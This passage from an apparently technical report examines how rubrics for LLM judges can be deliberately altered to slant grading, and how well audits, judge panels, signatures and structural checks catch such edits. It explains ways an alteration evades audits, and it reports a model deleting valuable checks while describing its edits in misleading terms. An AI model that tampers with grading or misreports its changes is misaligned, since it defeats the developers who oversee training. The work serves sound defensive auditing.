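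A developer with less money should drop whole steps before shrinking all of them. Leaving out two of the four subjects saves 800 calls and doesn't weaken the other tests. Halving the overall test saves 640 calls but raises its minimum detectable effect from 5 points to about 6.6.

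## Whether an audit can catch a deliberately altered rubric

The sample sizes above assume that nobody is trying to defeat the audit. Someone who deliberately alters a rubric may know which benchmark the developer will check it against. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* found that edits could preserve a judge's agreement with human labels on a benchmark while lowering its accuracy on the material the developer wants graded (the target domain) by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness.

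### What common defences left of the loss

The researchers tried three defences. They added two or four worked examples to the judge's prompt, took a majority vote of three judges, and required the altered rubric to also keep its accuracy on a second benchmark. The table gives the remaining loss, in percentage points, compared with the main judge (Qwen3-14B) under the original rubric. Each row covers 1,000 pairs of responses.

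| Target domain | No defence | Worked examples | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The worked examples made little difference, and on creative writing the loss grew slightly. None of them came from the target domain, so examples from that domain might help more.

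The vote recovered at most 3.7 points, because all three judges used the same altered rubric. That figure is approximate because the study compares three judges under the altered rubric with one judge, Qwen3-14B, under the original. If the panel would have beaten Qwen3-14B under the original rubric, the alteration hurt the panel more than the table shows.

The second benchmark helped most in three of the four rows, but on RMB it recovered nothing and would have misled a developer. Under the altered rubric, the judge's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.2% on the second benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on RMB. A second benchmark probably helps only to the extent that it resembles the target domain.

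Reading the rubrics didn't expose the alterations either. Two language models and a group of people compared the altered rubrics with the originals, without knowing which was which, and did not rate the altered ones as worse. Each comparison had only 30 evaluations per type of rater, so the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. The raters were also comparing the general quality of the two texts, and a reviewer who sees each change marked and asks how it would affect a verdict might do better.

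None of these checks was a full perturbation audit, which would use equivalent rewrites, repeated runs and a count of flips against a frozen reference. The study therefore doesn't measure how well such an audit would catch an altered rubric, though part of the answer follows from what each design compares.

### What each design can miss

A test of equivalent rewrites does not use the original rubric, so it can miss a deliberate alteration, just as it can miss the new rule about seeing a doctor in the earlier example. The companion test by Weng and colleagues, which replaces a strict policy with a lenient one, can also miss an alteration, because a judge can respond correctly to a change of standard and still apply a slanted rule.

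Equivalent rewrites can catch an alteration that depends on a particular phrase rather than on what the rubric asks for. Paraphrasing removes the phrase, and the affected verdicts should then move back in the same direction, so an auditor should check the direction of the flips as well as their number. When Weng and colleagues' rewrites put safe conduct before unsafe conduct, GPT-5.4-mini had an excess flip rate of only 0.5%, but its flips went towards "safe" significantly more often than away from it (p = 0.003).

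The losses in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* mostly remained when three different models voted, which suggests that they came from the content of the rubrics rather than one model's reaction to a phrase. They would probably also have remained if the rubrics had been paraphrased, though the study did not test this.

To close this gap, people can compare the current rubric with a stored original on the six dimensions of meaning that Weng and colleagues used to certify rewrites. Their annotators missed at most 30% of the deliberate changes of meaning, and probably fewer, since some of those rewrites may not have changed the meaning. But nobody was trying to deceive the annotators, and someone hiding a change might escape detection more often.

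Comparing verdicts with those of a frozen reference does involve the original rubric, and the published accuracies suggest what the comparison would have shown. With two possible verdicts, accuracy can't fall by 27.9 points unless at least 27.9% of the verdicts flip. An auditor who ran both rubrics on the RMB pairs would have seen at least that many flips, far more than ordinary rewording usually causes, and wouldn't have needed human labels to see them. A loss of 4.6 points guarantees only that at least 4.6% of the verdicts flip, and a change that small could easily be mistaken for the effect of rewording or jitter.

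This comparison works only if the auditor samples the right kind of item. Benchmark items might have shown much less, although verdicts on them could also have flipped in both directions without changing the accuracy. The auditor should test each important domain separately, using recent material from the judge's actual work. They should draw the sample after the rubric is final and keep it from anyone who edits the rubric, since an editor who knows the items can make sure that the verdicts on them stay the same.

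Labelled items need the same protection. Asgari and colleagues had a model revise a rubric for summaries, then screened the revision with the same labelled summaries that had shaped the rubric. Only one more correct summary failed under the revised rubric, so the revision was accepted. On other summaries, the share of correct ones that passed fell from 78% to 59%.

The auditor still needs human labels to learn whether a shift is an improvement, and the labels should come from the target domain. By the earlier formula, about 40 labelled pairs would be enough to detect the largest loss, but detecting the smallest would require about 1,100 if 30% of verdicts flipped.

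A panel of judges is the weakest of the three designs against tampering if every judge reads the same rubric, because they then share its slant. A panel can still help explain a shift in verdicts. In Weng and colleagues' study, rewording the policy flipped different judges' verdicts on mostly different items. For every pair of judges, less than 20% of the items that flipped for either judge flipped for both. So if a revised rubric flips the same items for several judges, the cause is more likely a change in meaning than sensitivity to wording. That pattern is a reason to read the revision closely, but a justified revision would also produce it.

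### Why verdicts cannot reveal intent

Two incidents at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, show that an honest mistake and a deliberate breach can look alike. Both involved Grok's own instructions, not a judge's rubric. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Grok temporarily refused to use sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder said an employee had changed the prompt, thinking it would help, without asking anyone to confirm this. In May, an unauthorized change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said in a statement published by VentureBeat that the change violated its policies and bypassed its review process. In each case, users could see Grok's new political slant, but only the company's records could show how the prompt had been changed.

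A developer can't infer intent from the size of a shift either. Claude Opus's reviews of Asgari and colleagues' hand-written checks, described earlier, made the rubric reject nearly every correct report, although nobody meant any harm. An audit of verdicts can show that a revision does damage, but a developer needs a record of changes to find out who made it and why.

Joint guidance from the NSA, a US intelligence agency, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends tracking the origin of the data behind AI systems and using digital signatures to authenticate revisions. The guidance concerns data in general, but the same methods suit a rubric that produces training labels. They could work like this:

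1. The editor submits the new rubric with a reason for each change.
2. A second person reviews the changes and the results of the audit.
3. If the reviewer approves, they sign the file with a private key that the editor doesn't have.
4. The grading program checks the signature before every run and stops if it doesn't match.
5. The program stores the rubric's version with every label.

Someone who can replace both the rubric file and its stored hash can hide a change. If the rubric is also signed, they would need the private key too. Neither method tests whether the approved text is fair, and a rubric that was altered before it was signed will still pass the signature check.

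The signed file should include everything that affects the verdict. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* hashes the checklist, the score descriptions and the rules about evidence together, but that hash may still leave out the program that combines the judge's answers. In one of Asgari and colleagues' tests, a report originally had to pass every check. Allowing it to fail one, with the rubric's wording unchanged, raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%.

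Chen and colleagues point out that replacing a bad rubric doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already trained on its labels. If the developer stored the rubric version with each label, they can find the affected labels, grade those items again and retrain the model.

Reviewing every change would have caught the February edit to Grok's prompt, which users noticed on reading it. Less obvious changes can get past a reviewer who relies on the stated reasons. Asgari and colleagues' rubric for security reports included a check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. Opus deleted this check from nearly every version, in one case plausibly calling it "the vague completeness check". The share of reports caught for omitting an unforeseen weakness fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. On the summaries, Opus said it had "tightened leniency clauses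 a literal judge could exploit", but it had reversed guidance derived from the human labels, and the judge failed many more correct summaries. A reviewer therefore needs to see how each change affects verdicts on labelled items.

### Tracing a shift to one criterion

For rubrics made up of yes-or-no checks, Asgari and colleagues have a simple way to divide the responsibility. It applies when an answer must pass every check. If several checks fail the same answer, each receives an equal share:

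share = 1 / (number of checks that failed the answer)

This is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a result among contributors. It is simple here because, if the checks are added to the rubric in random order, the verdict becomes "fail" when the first failing check is added, and each failing check is equally likely to be first.

Suppose that a revised rubric rejects three answers that people consider correct. Check A alone fails one answer, A and B both fail another, and A, B and C all fail the last. The blame divides as follows:

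- A: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83
- B: 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83
- C: 1/3 = 0.33

The shares add up to three, the number of wrongly rejected answers. If A is new, the reviewer should look at it first. But removing A would correct only one of the three rejections, because B still fails the other two answers.

The same sum over flawed answers shows which checks are useful. A check is especially valuable if it is the only one to fail a flawed answer. Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had ever failed a correct report. An auditor could use the same figures to notice that a revision has removed a rubric's most useful checks, whatever the reason.

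A check can score zero because it is useless or because none of the labelled items needed it. In Asgari and colleagues' experiment, each system had only one labelled report that omitted an unforeseen weakness. Their method held out the label of the report it was scoring, which left no labelled example that needed the check for omissions. The method therefore let the models delete the check. The researchers recommend at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw. Someone trying to remove protection against a rare harm will find it easiest where the developer has no labelled examples of that harm.

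Structural checks examine the text of the criteria, so they need no labels. In Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, three language models vote on whether each criterion meets five conditions:

- it measures only one kind of behaviour
- its scoring conditions do not contradict one another
- a judge can apply it using only the prompt, the response and any supplied context
- it describes high and low scores concretely
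- it is clear when the criterion applies

These checks can flag a criterion that combines two demands or doesn't define its scope, either of which makes an alteration harder to notice. They can't detect a slant in a clearly written rule such as "Treat any mention of a dose as a safety risk," which arguably meets all five conditions.

The results also suggest that a well-formed rubric isn't necessarily a good one. Judges agreed with human preferences 64.8% of the time when using the rubrics with the highest structural score (4.45 out of 5), and 68.2% of the time when using those with the lowest (2.12). Structural checks can therefore supplement labels from the target domain but can't replace them.

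The *PReMISE* audit has four parts, which cover structure, reliability, agreement with human preferences, and resistance to responses that exploit a criterion. To test the last of these, one model writes a response meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores it, and another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response is an exploit. One set of rubrics had some of the highest agreement between judges in the study (0.56, where 1 is perfect), but the judge still gave a high score to a response identified as an exploit in 52% of attempts. The set with the lowest agreement (0.32) had a success rate of only 30%. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can exploit a rubric.

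This part of the audit changes the responses, not the rubric, but running it before and after a revision could show whether the revision has opened a loophole. The exact rates should be treated with caution because people confirmed only about 73% of the exploits the model identified. Roy and colleagues also say the framework isn't meant for rules that should override people's preferences, such as minimum safety requirements. A developer would need other checks for those rules, which matters because the largest loss in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* was in harmlessness.

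One of their measures, how often each criterion applies to prompts from different sources, could help an auditor choose which domains to test. If a new criterion applies mainly to questions about children's medicines, the auditor can collect extra items on that subject, even if the editor described the change as general.

### A trial that would measure detection

To find out how often audits catch altered rubrics, researchers could mix altered and honestly revised rubrics and give them to auditors who don't know which are which. One version might start from 150 different rubrics, since several revisions of the same rubric would not be independent:

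| Number | Type of revision | Instructions to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Deliberately altered | Lower accuracy in a target domain while keeping benchmark accuracy |
| 50 | Honestly revised | Fix a documented problem, changing the meaning if necessary |
| 50 | Equivalent | Change the wording and keep the meaning |

The researchers would keep the altered rubrics private, because publishing them would help people tamper with real ones. Each team of auditors would get the stored original, the revision and a fixed number of judge calls. One team might use only equivalent rewrites, a second a frozen reference, and a third a panel of judges. A fourth would read the marked-up changes without running a judge, and a fifth would combine all these methods with human labels from the target domain. The teams would accept or reject each revision and name the criterion or domain that worried them.

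Other people would separately label enough target items to establish which revisions did harm, since some altered rubrics would be harmless and some honest ones harmful. The results should therefore report how often a team rejected a harmful revision and whether it could tell a deliberate alteration from an honest mistake that did similar damage. A team that looks only at verdicts should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

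The trial's results have to include both misses and false alarms, because an audit could avoid all misses by rejecting every revision. False alarms matter even more if tampering is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 revisions are altered, and an audit catches 90% of those but also rejects 10% of the honest ones. It would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of them would be correct. The developer would need a quick way to investigate each alarm, such as checking the record of changes, or reviewers would soon ignore them.

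Fifty altered rubrics would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a team caught 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 89%. At the prices assumed for the earlier audit plan, running the whole plan on all 150 rubrics would cost each team about $10,000 for judge calls and at least $120,000 for human work, not counting the target-domain labels.

Half of the people writing altered rubrics should know how the audits work, but not which items the audits use. Detection rates from writers who know nothing about the audits would probably overstate how often audits would catch altered rubrics at a developer whose staff can read the audit procedure.
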